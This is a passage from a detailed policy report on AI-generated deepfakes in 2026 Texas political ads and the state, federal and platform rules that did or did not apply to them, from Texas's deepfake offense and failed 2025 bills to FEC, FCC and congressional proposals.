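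Intent to deceive would have been easier to argue against Paxton than against Patrick. A seminarian reading a Bible is ordinary, and the ad ends with the synthetic Talarico speaking conversationally. Paxton's lawyers would have replied that a Bible with six genders in Genesis is obvious satire and that the real Talarico had expressed most of the ideas. A jury could reasonably have accepted either view. The changes to Talarico's wording would have helped the prosecution, because they make it harder to claim that the ad only dramatized what he had said.

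The dates would have been a problem here too, because the ad was probably out by September 8, 56 days before the election. It is unclear whether the campaign still ran it after October 4. If the campaign bought television time for the ad in October, each broadcast would have been a new publication inside the window. If the ad only remained on X and YouTube, a court would have had to decide, as with Patrick's ads, whether leaving a video online counts as publishing it.

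### *Ex parte Stafford* and the law's chances in court

A prosecution would also have exposed the law to a First Amendment challenge. In September 2024, the Court of Criminal Appeals struck down subsection (b) of the same section, which made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign communication. The deepfake provision remains in force, but it shares some of the wording that troubled the court.

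The defendant, John Morgan Stafford, was a Democratic activist and former candidate for the Plano City Council. Prosecutors accused him of sending text messages about local nonpartisan races that seemed to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. He challenged the law before trial and lost, but an appeals court in Dallas ruled for him in 2023, and the Court of Criminal Appeals upheld that decision.

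In *Ex Parte Stafford*, McClure (2024), writing for the majority, applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. McClure accepted that preventing dishonest conduct in elections is a compelling interest. But subsection (b) failed the second part of the test because it could punish true statements, anonymous messages and parody, and because it did not require the misrepresentation to be material, meaning that it would matter to voters.

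McClure's criticism of the intent requirement in subsection (b) applies directly to the deepfake offense. Subsection (b) required an intent "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election," and the deepfake offense uses the same phrase. McClure found it far too broad, since "influencing elections is the essence of political speech." The deepfake offense also does not require the deception to be material. On its face, it would cover a candidate who used AI to show himself catching a large fish, if he hoped voters would believe it and like him for it.

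The two subsections still differ considerably. Subsection (b) could apply to true statements, while the deepfake offense covers only videos of things that did not happen, made by someone who intended to deceive. In an *Ex Parte Stafford* concurrence joined by three other judges, Keller (2024) suggested that a narrower definition might have saved subsection (b), such as one limited to people who "assert as fact" that a message came from a false source. The deepfake law's intent requirement limits that offense in much the same way.

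Keller's main concern was parody. She gave *Saturday Night Live* and the satirical site The Onion as examples of speech that subsection (b) could punish, because both put words into politicians' mouths. Patrick's football ad is the same kind of speech. A court that wanted to uphold the deepfake law would therefore probably stress that it doesn't cover parody, which would have helped Patrick.

Guidry predicted in 2024 that the deepfake provision would survive a challenge. She wrote after the Dallas court's decision but before the higher court's, so she could not consider McClure's criticism of the shared wording. Her argument about intent to deceive is still good, but her prediction now looks less certain. Judge Kevin Yeary, the lone dissenter in *Stafford*, argued that the court had to interpret subsection (b) narrowly if that was necessary to save it (Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, 2024).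 His approach would have made such laws easier to defend.

The 30-day limit might also help the law in court. Judges often prefer that people answer false speech with true speech instead of asking the state to punish it. McClure repeated that principle but acknowledged that true speech might not always be an adequate substitute for the law. The state argued that rebuttals may come too late in a campaign. That argument is most convincing in the last days before a vote, when a candidate has little time to expose a fake. Goodwin answered the football ad in a video three days after Patrick posted it, with eight weeks left before election day.

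## The Texas disclosure bills that failed in 2025

Texas lawmakers already knew about the gaps in the deepfake offense when Goodwin went to the police. In 2025 the House passed a bill to require labels on altered campaign ads, and the Senate passed one to widen the offense, but neither chamber voted on the other's bill.

### The mailer that showed Phelan hugging Pelosi

In the spring of 2024, Texas House Speaker Dade Phelan, a Republican from Beaumont, faced David Covey in a primary runoff. The political committee Club for Growth Action sent voters a mailer that showed Phelan in an intimate hug with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the U.S. House. Pelosi had apparently been hugging Hakeem Jeffries, the new Democratic leader, whose face the mailer replaced with Phelan's. The other side showed Phelan at a lectern at a Texas House Democratic Caucus news conference, and that scene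 had not happened either.

The mailer was legal because, as The Texas Tribune explained, the 2019 law covered only videos and the mailer had gone out just before the 30-day window opened. The election lawyer Andrew Cates brought up the mailer at the end of a House hearing on AI that April. He wanted lawmakers to extend the law to images, sound and text and to make the offense a third-degree felony, because political groups fear felonies but may not know about misdemeanors. The committee's chair, Giovanni Capriglione, asked, "what's a video but multiple images played really quickly?" and seemed open to an update.

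Phelan won the runoff by 366 votes. He later told the House that his voters had become so unsure of what was real that some refused to believe President Trump had endorsed Covey, though he had. This is only an anecdote, but the confusion probably helped Phelan, so he had little reason to make the story up.

### What Phelan's bill required

Phelan was no longer speaker when he brought House Bill 366 to the 2025 session. The version that passed the House, *H.B. No. 366*, covered any political ad with an image, audio recording or video of a candidate's or officeholder's "appearance, speech, or conduct that did not occur in reality." It named generative AI as one way to make such material but also covered material made without it. Texas Scorecard's *Dade Phelan Doubles Down on Meme Regulation Bill Despite First Amendment Concerns* reported critics' complaints that the bill covered simple Photoshop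 edits. But a bill limited to AI might have missed the mailer that prompted House Bill 366, since ordinary photo software can swap one face for another.

An ad of this kind would have needed a disclosure that the event shown "did not occur in reality." A label reading only "AI GENERATED," like the one on the Republican committee's March ad, might not have been enough, because it discloses how the footage was made but not that the candidate never did what it shows. The Texas Ethics Commission would have set the label's font, size and color, so campaigns could not have chosen tiny or faint text.

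The bill applied to every candidate, officeholder and political committee. It also applied to anyone else who spent more than $100 on political advertising in a reporting period, and to anyone who published a covered ad for pay. Under the bill's text, the $100 threshold did not apply to candidates or committees, although news reports often said it did.

Leaving off the label would have been a Class A misdemeanor, like the existing deepfake offense. A prosecutor would have had to show that the person acted knowingly and meant to influence an election, but not that the person meant to deceive anyone. The bill had no 30-day window. It exempted superficial edits, such as changes in brightness, and internet companies, broadcasters and billboard owners that carried other people's ads. It did not exempt satire.

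Phelan's original draft applied to everyone and had no intent requirement. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 366* shows that the committee version added the intent requirement, the limits on who was covered and the protections for companies that carry ads. On the House floor, Phelan added the exception for superficial edits.

### The House debate

Phelan argued that political ads already had to name their sponsors and that his bill only added a second notice. Opponents saw the bill as a restriction on speech that carried possible jail time. Representative Andy Hopper said the government should not be "a nanny state police force," The Texas Tribune (2025) reported, and other conservatives warned that the state could jail people over silly memes.

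That warning was partly right. The bill usually would not have covered someone who posted a homemade meme for free, but it would have covered a private citizen who paid $101 to promote it. *Don't let Texas criminalize free political speech* (2025), an essay from the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), made this point and gave the example of a picture of an opponent with a giant cartoon head. FIRE called the label "compelled speech," meaning that the state would force people to add a message to their own opinions.

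The penalty was probably a bigger problem than the label, since a label interferes with a joke much less than a ban does. According to Mondaq's *Texas House Bill 366*, Phelan argued that fines alone might not deter wealthy people and organizations. That is a good reason to threaten a rich political committee with more than a fine, but it doesn't justify a penalty of up to a year in jail for the person with the $101 meme. Lawmakers could have reserved the criminal penalty for large spenders or repeat offenders.

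Representative Brent Money objected that the bill would let the Ethics Commission decide what is true. The bill gave the commission power only over the form of the label. But the commission also handles civil complaints about campaign ads, so it might sometimes have had to decide whether an event shown in an ad took place. That is usually a narrower question than whether a political claim is true. For example, the commission could find that Phelan never hugged Pelosi without judging whether he was too friendly to Democrats.

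Another critic, Representative Tony Tinderholt, noticed that the bill's number matched Phelan's margin of victory and asked whether this made the bill look like a personal vendetta. "It's simply a bill number," Phelan answered, according to The Texas Tribune. But he also told the House that a deceptive ad "could change 366 votes very easily," the Dallas Observer reported.

The House passed the bill 102 to 40 on April 30. Democrats held only 62 of the 150 seats, so at least 40 Republicans must have voted for it. Its fiercest opponents had the backing of the West Texas billionaire Tim Dunn and had sided with the effort to remove Phelan as speaker.

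### How the House and Senate bills died

The Senate received HB 366 the same day, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists no later action. Patrick, who oversaw the assignment of bills to Senate committees, never sent it to one, so it did not get a hearing or a vote.

Patrick did not answer the Tribune's questions about Phelan's bills, so his reasons are unclear. The two men had feuded for years, and the feud became much worse after Patrick attacked Phelan for letting the House impeach Paxton in 2023. At least one other ethics bill by Phelan also passed the House and was never assigned to a Senate committee, which suggests that the bills stalled partly because they were Phelan's. But ethics bills by other lawmakers failed too, and the only two ethics bills that had passed both chambers by late May weakened existing rules.

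Senators were willing to regulate deepfakes. On March 24 they had unanimously passed *S.B. No. 893*, a bill by Nathan Johnson, a Democrat, and Lois Kolkhorst, a Republican. The bill proposed removing the 30-day window from the existing offense and extending the offense to audio, with a lesser offense for altered images. It also proposed letting people shown in an illegal fake ask a judge to order its makers to stop. The existing deepfake section has no such provision.

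Unlike HB 366, the Senate bill required an intent to deceive and exempted anything that "a reasonable viewer would understand to be a satirical representation." Johnson said anyone who wanted to make a candidate look like the flying monkeys in *The Wizard of Oz* was welcome to. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, testified in favor of the bill. FIRE attacked the bill in its essay for leaving "deceptive" undefined but did not mention the satire exemption, which addresses much of the group's concern about jokes.

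The bill went to the House Elections Committee on April 9, according to FastDemocracy, and had no hearing there. The committee's Republican chair, Matt Shaheen, did not respond to the Tribune's request for comment. Johnson thought lawmakers generally found inaction safer because "it's harder to blame someone for inaction than it is for action."

Phelan proposed the same kind of disclosure rule again that summer, in *H.B. No. 142*, when Abbott called the Legislature back for a special session. Open States' *HB 142* lists the bill's filing on July 21 and no later action. In a November editorial, The Dallas Morning News (2025) argued that labeling manipulated images was still "a worthwhile effort," and pointed to Sora, OpenAI's new app for making realistic videos.

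### Four other bills

Several lawmakers proposed other changes in the same session, and none of their bills became law.

*H.B. No. 401*, by Mary González, a Democrat from El Paso, would have deleted "within 30 days of an election" from the existing offense and left the rest unchanged, including the intent to deceive.

**HB 556.** González also proposed *H.B. No. 556*, which would have kept the window but covered more kinds of media. It would have replaced "deep fake video" with "artificially generated media," defined to include images, audio, video, radio broadcasts and written text made or modified with generative AI "or other computer software" with the intent to deceive. It would also have dropped the requirement that the material show a real person doing something that never happened. Read literally, the bill would have criminalized almost any deliberate lie about a candidate typed on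 a computer and published in the last month of a campaign. A court that followed the *Stafford* ruling would very likely have struck it down.

**SB 228.** Royce West, a Democratic senator from Dallas, proposed a ban with no time limit and no exception for labeled ads. *S.B. No. 228* would have applied to political ads containing a "realistic but false or inaccurate" depiction of a candidate or officeholder made with generative AI. The depiction also had to give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the "unaltered, original version" would have. Breaking the ban would have been a Class B misdemeanor, which in Texas carries up to 180 days in jail.

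**HB 2795.** Talarico filed a bill on deepfakes in 2025, more than a year before the Republican committee released its deepfake of him. *H.B. No. 2795* would have removed the 30-day window for videos and created a lesser offense for altered images. The defense for clearly labeled content and the exemption for satire would have applied to images but not videos. FIRE described the bill as the House companion of the Johnson and Kolkhorst bill, although the Senate's final version also covered audio and exempted satirical videos.

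### What the bills would have done to the September ads

None of these bills, including Talarico's own, would have applied to Paxton's ad in the U.S. Senate race. All of them placed their rules in the part of the Election Code that excludes candidates for federal office, and none changed that exclusion. The last column of the table therefore treats Paxton as if he had been running for state office.

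| Bill | Patrick's football ad | Paxton's ad, in a state race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HB 366 (Phelan) | Legal only with a label | Legal only with a label |
| SB 893 (Johnson and Kolkhorst) | Probably exempt as satire | Possibly a crime |
| HB 401 (González) | Possibly a crime, but hard to prove | Possibly a crime |
| HB 556 (González) | No difference | No difference |
| SB 228 (West) | Unclear | Possibly a crime |
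| HB 2795 (Talarico) | Possibly a crime, but hard to prove | Possibly a crime |

Phelan's bill would have had the clearest effect, because Patrick was a candidate and his ad showed three officeholders doing things they had not done. His spokesman's two defenses, that the ad was a parody and that it came out too early, would not have mattered. The campaign could still have run the ad with the same content if it had added a label in the commission's format.

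HB 401 and HB 2795 would have removed Patrick's best defense, which is the date of his ad. Goodwin would not have needed to argue about when an election begins or whether an old post still counts as published. But a prosecutor would still have had to prove that the campaign meant to deceive viewers with a scene about a happiness tax. Paxton's ad would have been easier to prosecute under either bill because its scene was more believable.

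HB 556 would have made no difference, because it kept the window and both campaigns released their ads about eight weeks before election day.

West's bill is the hardest to apply because it was written for real recordings that someone had altered. Both September ads showed invented events, so no "unaltered, original version" existed. A court might have compared Paxton's ad with Talarico's sermons and speeches instead, and the line about six genders gives a different impression from what he said about biological sex. Goodwin's brisket tax has no known source for such a comparison. The bill also had no exemption for parody, though Patrick could have argued that an obvious joke doesn't change anyone's understanding of Goodwin's conduct.

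### Prospects for the 2027 session

As a result of the election, Democrats will run the Texas House when the Legislature meets in January 2027, while Republicans keep the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*). Goodwin will replace Patrick as the Senate's presiding officer. Under the Senate's current rules, she could send a disclosure bill to a committee, but the Republican majority could change those rules.

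*Democrats Are Filing Bills Like A Majority Party* (Davis, 2026) reports that lawmakers filed 1,262 bills on November 9, the first day of filing. González alone filed 42, according to *First day of pre-filing in the Texas House* (Tammye, 2026). No lawmaker is known to have filed or promised a new bill on deepfakes in campaign ads by early December, though one could easily have gone unnoticed among so many. Members can file until 60 days into the session, and most newly elected members cannot file until they take office.

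A bill like Johnson and Kolkhorst's probably has the best chance of passing, because a Republican Senate has already approved one with no votes against. Its satire exemption would probably exclude ads like Patrick's. A labeling bill like Phelan's would cover those ads, but it would need the support of a Senate that has never voted on one. Neither bill would apply to ads from future U.S. Senate candidates unless lawmakers also removed the exclusion for federal candidates.

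## Federal rules on AI in campaign ads

Federal law required Paxton to put his name on "King James" but not to tell viewers that the Talarico in it was AI-generated. The Texas deepfake offense excludes candidates for federal office, so any rule on AI in the ad would have had to come from the FEC, the FCC or Congress, and none of them had adopted one. On June 30, the law firm Wiley advised clients in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that federal law "does not yet regulate these kinds of ads." In September, Axios called federal legislation on the subject "essentially nonexistent."

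### What Paxton had to disclose

A federal candidate's ad has to say who paid for it. On television, the candidate must also appear on screen, or speak over a picture of himself, and say that he approved the message. Paxton does this at the end of "King James." The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) explained that these notices appear to apply to AI-generated ads too, but that they do not have to tell the audience that AI was used.

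The approval statement gives viewers some protection. Anyone who watched "King James" to the end learned that it came from Talarico's opponent, but not that the footage was synthetic. Someone who saw only a clip might not have learned either fact.

Party committees and other outside groups generally have to identify themselves in ads that urge people to vote for or against a federal candidate, but they do not have to mention AI. The faint "AI GENERATED" label on the Republican committee's March ad was voluntary under federal law.

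### The ban on posing as another campaign

The federal rule that comes closest to covering deepfakes is a ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority" in the Federal Election Campaign Act. Under it, federal candidates and their agents may not falsely present themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate or party "on a matter which is damaging" to that candidate or party. It also bars anyone from falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

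The Institute for Free Speech's *REG 2023-02* (2024), a comment to the FEC from a group that opposes most regulation of political speech, gave an example of the first offense. Candidate Smith's campaign puts out an ad that claims to come from Candidate Jones's campaign, in order to damage Jones. The offense is lying about who is speaking, so it does not cover an ad in which Smith openly lies about Jones, however bad the lie.

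For most of "King James," the voice and face are those of Paxton's opponent, Talarico, so a viewer who was fooled would think Talarico had chosen the words. One could therefore argue that Paxton's campaign was speaking as Talarico. But Paxton then appears and takes responsibility for the ad, which makes it very hard to claim that he passed it off as Talarico's. The same problem would arise with almost any deepfake whose sponsor openly approves it.

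The ban would fit a different kind of deepfake much better. Suppose Paxton's staff had made a video of Talarico announcing that he had quit the race and posted it, without a sponsor's name, on an account that looked like Talarico's. They would be falsely claiming to speak for Talarico, and the video would plainly be "damaging," which the FEC has interpreted to mean intended to suppress votes for the misrepresented candidate.

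The first part of the ban applies only to candidates and the people or organizations they control, so it would not ordinarily cover a party committee, a super PAC or a nonprofit. Citizens for Sanity could have violated the second part if it had used its singing Talarico to collect donations in his name, but using the imitation only to attack him did not raise that problem.

### Why the FEC did not write an AI rule

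Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose Texas director commented on the June ads, tried to get the FEC to interpret the ban more broadly. In June 2023 the commissioners deadlocked on whether to ask for public comment on the group's first petition. Public Citizen filed another on July 13, and in August the commission agreed to take comments. It received more than 2,000.

In its petition, Public Citizen asked for a rule against "deliberately false AI-generated content" that fraudulently misrepresents another candidate or party. A campaign could have avoided the rule by clearly and conspicuously disclosing that AI had made the content and that it did not show real events. Public Citizen also wanted to allow parody.

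Such a rule might well have covered "King James," unless Paxton could show that the ad was parody, though a prominent label would have made it legal. The rule would not have covered most of the other deepfakes of Talarico, because outside groups made them. Public Citizen's Lisa Gilbert acknowledged to the Associated Press (2023) that the law would not let the FEC require such groups to disclose AI imitations of candidates.

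On September 19, 2024, the commission declined to write the rule. It voted 3 to 1 against new rules, with two abstentions, and then 5 to 1 for guidance on the existing ban, according to the American Association of Political Consultants' *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024). The Federal Election Commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), states that the ban already covers the fraud by any means, including AI, and that the commission would apply it case by case.

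The guidance clarified the limits of the ban. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the legal question is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party, which can be done with a forged signature or a cloned voice. The guidance binds neither the commission nor the public. It confirms that the law applies to AI, but it is not a general ban on deepfakes, and the legal status of openly sponsored ones remains about the same.

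The Institute for Free Speech had argued that the FEC had no power to do more. It said Public Citizen was asking a campaign finance agency to police defamation, which is a matter for courts. It also doubted that the commissioners could recognize parody. The musician Kid Rock had sold merchandise for a supposed Senate campaign that he said was a parody to promote his concerts. The FEC's lawyers and one commissioner treated the campaign as real, while three commissioners voted to dismiss the case.

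The argument about the FEC's power is the stronger of the two. The statute concerns people who misrepresent whom they speak for, and a rule against false depictions of an opponent would have gone well beyond that. The Kid Rock case raises a fair concern about parody, but a campaign worried about how the FEC would interpret its joke could have added a label. The institute replied that many speakers would think a label spoils their message. That is true of some jokes, but labeling is a small burden for a campaign that has made a real person appear to say invented words.

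Defamation law offered Talarico little practical help. He would have had to prove that Paxton's campaign knowingly or recklessly published a false statement that harmed his reputation. The campaign knew that the reading never took place, but courts do not usually treat an altered quotation as false unless the change materially alters its meaning, and Talarico had said much of what the ad attributed to him. The line about six genders would have been his best example of such a change. A lawsuit would also have lasted well beyond November and kept the remarks in the news.

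Two of the commissioners who supported the guidance called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped that Congress would pass broader legislation (*Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard*, 2024). By the time Paxton released his ad, they were the only commissioners left.

### The commission without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and Trump fired Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. Another Republican, Trey Trainor, left that fall to run for Congress in Texas but lost. The New York Times called the lapse the agency's longest in half a century, according to Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026).

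The commission therefore could not have acted on "King James" before the election even if the ad had clearly broken the law. It also could not have reconsidered its 2024 decision. CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reported that Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, had asked the FEC in July for help with artificial intelligence. The two remaining commissioners could not adopt a rule in response.

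The Senate took up two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, only after the election. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the Rules Committee approved them on party lines on December 1. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the full Senate was likely to confirm them on the evening of December 7. Until then, the FEC had no quorum.

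Confirmation would give the commission four members, two from each party. It needs four votes to write a rule or pursue a violation, so any one member could block either. The new members would also inherit a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. Work on an AI rule would have to compete with those cases for the commission's time. Most of the commissioners in 2024 also seem to have believed that they lacked the power to write a broad AI rule.

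### The FCC's proposal for on-air notices

On July 25, 2024, the FCC voted to propose that broadcasters and certain other license holders announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content. They would have asked the ad's buyer whether it contained any. They would also have had to note it in their political files, the public records they keep of political advertising.

Because the proposal placed the duty on stations, it would have applied whether a candidate or an outside group paid for the ad. It could also have covered political issue ads, which campaign finance law mostly does not regulate. It would have applied to state races as well as federal ones, so a broadcast ad by Patrick would have needed the same announcement as one by Paxton.

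The FCC's proposal would have done much less online, where the agency's broadcasting rules do not apply. The most prominent Texas deepfakes, including "King James," are known to have appeared only online, so the proposal might have had almost no effect on them.

The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, objected to the proposal before the FCC had published it. He wrote to the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, that it would intrude on the FEC's authority and could confuse people before the election. An opinion piece in DC Journal described his letter as reading "a little like a turf war." Weintraub, then the FEC's vice chair, wrote three days after Cooksey that the FCC could contribute its expertise in telecommunications.

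The FCC did not finish the rule before the 2024 election. Brendan Carr, a Republican commissioner who had voted against it, became chairman in January 2025, and the commission does not appear to have returned to it since.

The FCC has clearer authority over phone calls. It ruled in February 2024 that calls with AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a robocall law, which makes them illegal without the recipient's prior consent. It also fined a Democratic consultant $6 million for a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, according to The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (2026). A robocall using a clone of Talarico's voice could have brought a similar penalty, but a video using the same voice could not.

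### Why stations cannot refuse a candidate's deepfake

If Paxton had bought television time for "King James," the stations would have had to run it unaltered. Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, the main federal law on broadcasting, gives a station "no power of censorship" over a candidate's own ad. The rule covers ads that include the candidate's voice or picture, as Paxton's does. A station may not cut a false sentence from such an ad or require an AI label before running it.

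The ban on censorship is meant to stop station owners from influencing elections by editing the ads of candidates they dislike. Another section of the Act requires commercial stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime, so a station generally could not avoid the ban by refusing to sell time to Senate candidates. Patrick had no right of access because he was running for state office, but a station that sold him time could not censor his ad either.

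Stations are not responsible for the content of candidates' ads because they have no choice about it. The Supreme Court held in *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959) that a candidate cannot win a defamation suit against a station for carrying an opponent's ad. Talarico could have sued Paxton, but not the stations, over "King James."

Outside groups have neither protection. A station may refuse an ad from a super PAC, a party committee or a nonprofit, and can be sued for defamation over one it runs. Candidates who object to an outside group's ad therefore often send a legal demand to the stations as well as the sponsor. If the American Principles Project had bought television time for its remake of the "Daisy" ad, Talarico's lawyers could have asked every station in Texas to drop it. Any station could have agreed, or asked for a label before airing the ad.

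A deepfake in a candidate's own ad therefore gets the most protection on television, although the candidate is also the sponsor voters can most easily punish. That tradeoff is reasonable if voters know the footage is fake. Otherwise, they learn from the approval statement who is responsible for the ad, but not that its footage is fake.

Section 315 does not apply to websites such as X, YouTube and Facebook, which may refuse or label a candidate's ad under their own rules.

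### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties have sponsored bills that would change this. After the Republican committee's March ad, Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, called for protections "not just for politics, but for all Americans," Dale reported. The three main election bills take different approaches.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main provision | Effect on "King James" |
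| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Sens. Amy Klobuchar (D) and Josh Hawley (R); Rep. Julie Johnson (D-Texas) | Bans deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates | Possibly illegal, unless it is parody |
| AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026 | Rep. Joe Morelle (D) | Requires a statement that an ad uses generative AI | Legal with a label |
| AI Ads Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) and Rep. Ro Khanna (D) | Widens the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation | Unclear |

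The *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) would prohibit anyone from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The ban would not be limited to a 30-day window, and it would cover outside groups as well as candidates. Satire and parody would be exempt, as would news reports that make clear the material is false or of doubtful authenticity.

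The bill has two tests for deception. The first is whether a reasonable person would get a "fundamentally different understanding" from the altered version than from the original. Royce West's failed Texas bill used nearly the same words, which are hard to apply when no original exists. The second test, which solves that problem, is whether a reasonable person would believe the candidate really did or said what the video shows.

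Under this test, the Republican committee's March ad would have been easier to challenge than "King James" because nothing in its scene was absurd. Its label might have helped the committee argue that a reasonable viewer would not be deceived, but the bill does not automatically exempt labeled ads. Paxton could have defended "King James" as parody by pointing to its absurd verses, and Talarico's best reply would have been to point to its conversational closing lines.

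A candidate could sue directly to stop the distribution and seek damages. Courts would have to prioritize the request to stop distribution, but the candidate would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The right to sue would have mattered in 2026 because Talarico would not have needed a working FEC to sue.

Nothing in the bill reconciles it with the no-censorship rule. Its exemption for broadcasters covers news programs, not paid ads. If both laws were read literally, the Communications Act would require a station to run "King James" even if it knew the ad was deceptive, while the bill would prohibit the station from knowingly distributing it. A court would probably find a way to protect the station, but Congress could avoid the conflict by adding a sentence to the bill.

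An earlier version of the ban cleared the Senate Rules Committee on May 15, 2024, along with a labeling bill, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Rules Committee Reports Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024). Neither became law. Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in March 2025 with two other Democrats and the Republicans Hawley and Susan Collins. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as pending in August.

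Morelle introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* on July 23, with Johnson of Texas among the cosponsors. It would require a statement in political ads if generative AI had produced any of their images, audio or video. This requirement avoids arguments about who was deceived or whether an ad is funny. But an ad with an AI-generated sunset behind a real candidate could carry the same notice as an ad with an invented speech. Viewers would learn less from that notice than they would have from Phelan's Texas label, which had to disclose that the event shown never happened.

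The AI Ads Act, which Schiff and Khanna reintroduced in late July, would widen the existing misrepresentation ban. The FEC already interprets the ban to cover AI, so confirming this in the statute would change little. Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (2026) describes two other changes that matter more. The bill would extend the ban to everyone who falsely claims to act for a candidate, including outside groups, and would remove the requirement that the matter be "damaging." Schiff presented the bill as a way to stop ads that use a candidate's likeness to misrepresent that candidate's positions. Whether it would stop "King James" depends on whether a court thought Paxton had claimed to speak for Talarico, and the present law has the same weakness.

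A more general bill was moving faster. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a measure that would require platforms to remove unauthorized AI likenesses, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It appears to be the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a property right in their voice and likeness. The version introduced in 2025 exempted commentary, criticism, satire and parody, and a campaign would surely claim that its attack ad was at least one of these.

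Opponents mostly object to the power these bills would give the government over political speech. In 2024 Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the top Republican on the Rules Committee, raised such concerns about both the ban and the labeling bill, according to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*. The ban's text gives these concerns some support because it defines "deceptive" media but not "materially" or "satire or parody." Courts have also struck down some state bans on First Amendment grounds.

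The prospects for federal rules improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Morelle, the top Democrat on the committee that oversees federal elections, had said in May that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority, according to Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). Some Republicans have a personal reason to support regulation. An ad in Kentucky used AI-generated video to show the Republican congressman Thomas Massie on dates with two Democratic congresswomen. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and his administration regularly posts AI imagery.

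### Whether Congress could override state deepfake laws

While some members of Congress wanted federal rules on deepfakes, others tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general warned that the provision would endanger bans on deepfakes meant to mislead voters. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

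The House text exempted provisions with criminal penalties, so the Texas offense would probably have survived. The offense also does not mention AI, so a court might not have considered it an AI law. State labeling rules enforced through civil fines or private lawsuits would have been less likely to survive.

Trump tried a different method in December 2025, when he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed his advisers to draft legislation to override them. The order does not mention election deepfakes. It says the legislation should leave some subjects, such as child safety, to the states, but elections are not among them. It also directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make AI developers or "deployers" disclose information in ways that may violate the Constitution. A campaign that uses a video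 generator might count as a deployer.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law by early December 2026. The task force is not known to have challenged a law on election deepfakes. These efforts had therefore not changed the rules for Patrick's ads. A future preemption law could change them, depending on how it defined an AI law and whether it made an exception for elections.

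### The platforms' own rules

With no federal rule, the only AI disclosure requirements that might have applied to "King James" came from the companies that showed it to voters.

Google requires election advertisers to disclose synthetic or altered content that realistically depicts people or events. The advertiser ticks a box when setting up the ad, and Google then adds the notice itself for many ad formats. YouTube has a similar rule for ordinary videos, with an exception for clearly unrealistic ones. Crockett's cartoonish baby video carried YouTube's notice, though it was among the least deceptive of the Texas AI ads. News accounts of "King James" did not mention a notice.

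Meta requires political advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to disclose realistic images, video or audio that show a real person saying or doing something that never happened. It attaches a notice to the ad and can reject ads whose sponsors do not disclose. The video of Talarico singing seems to fit that description. The video itself had no disclaimer, but Meta's notice would have appeared outside it, so it is unclear whether Citizens for Sanity followed the rule.

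Meta's advertising rule does not apply to unpaid posts in the same way, and Meta has replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) and other lawmakers asked Meta how it handles deepfakes that are not ads and how long it takes to remove them. They also asked how its spending and staffing on election integrity compared with 2020 and 2024.

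X was the most important platform for the September ads, since both Paxton and Patrick posted theirs there. It bars deceptive synthetic media that is likely to cause harm but makes allowances for satire. In practice, it relies heavily on Community Notes, which users propose and X displays when people who usually disagree with each other rate them as helpful.

X added a note, proposed by an "experimental AI contributor," to the Republican committee's March ad. The note said the video was a deepfake and "not Talarico speaking," which was clearer than the committee's own label. But it described the script as Talarico's real past statements, and the text that The Dallas Express quoted did not mention the remarks the committee had added.

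Neither "King James" nor the football ad is known to have carried a similar note, and no platform is known to have removed any of the Texas deepfakes. Patrick's campaign, not X, appears to have taken down the football ad.

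## Other states' deepfake laws and the First Amendment

Most states have gone further than Congress by passing laws on AI in election ads. Some are much broader than the Texas offense. But courts have blocked several of these laws under the First Amendment, so a rule that covers more ads may not survive a court challenge.

### How many states have a law

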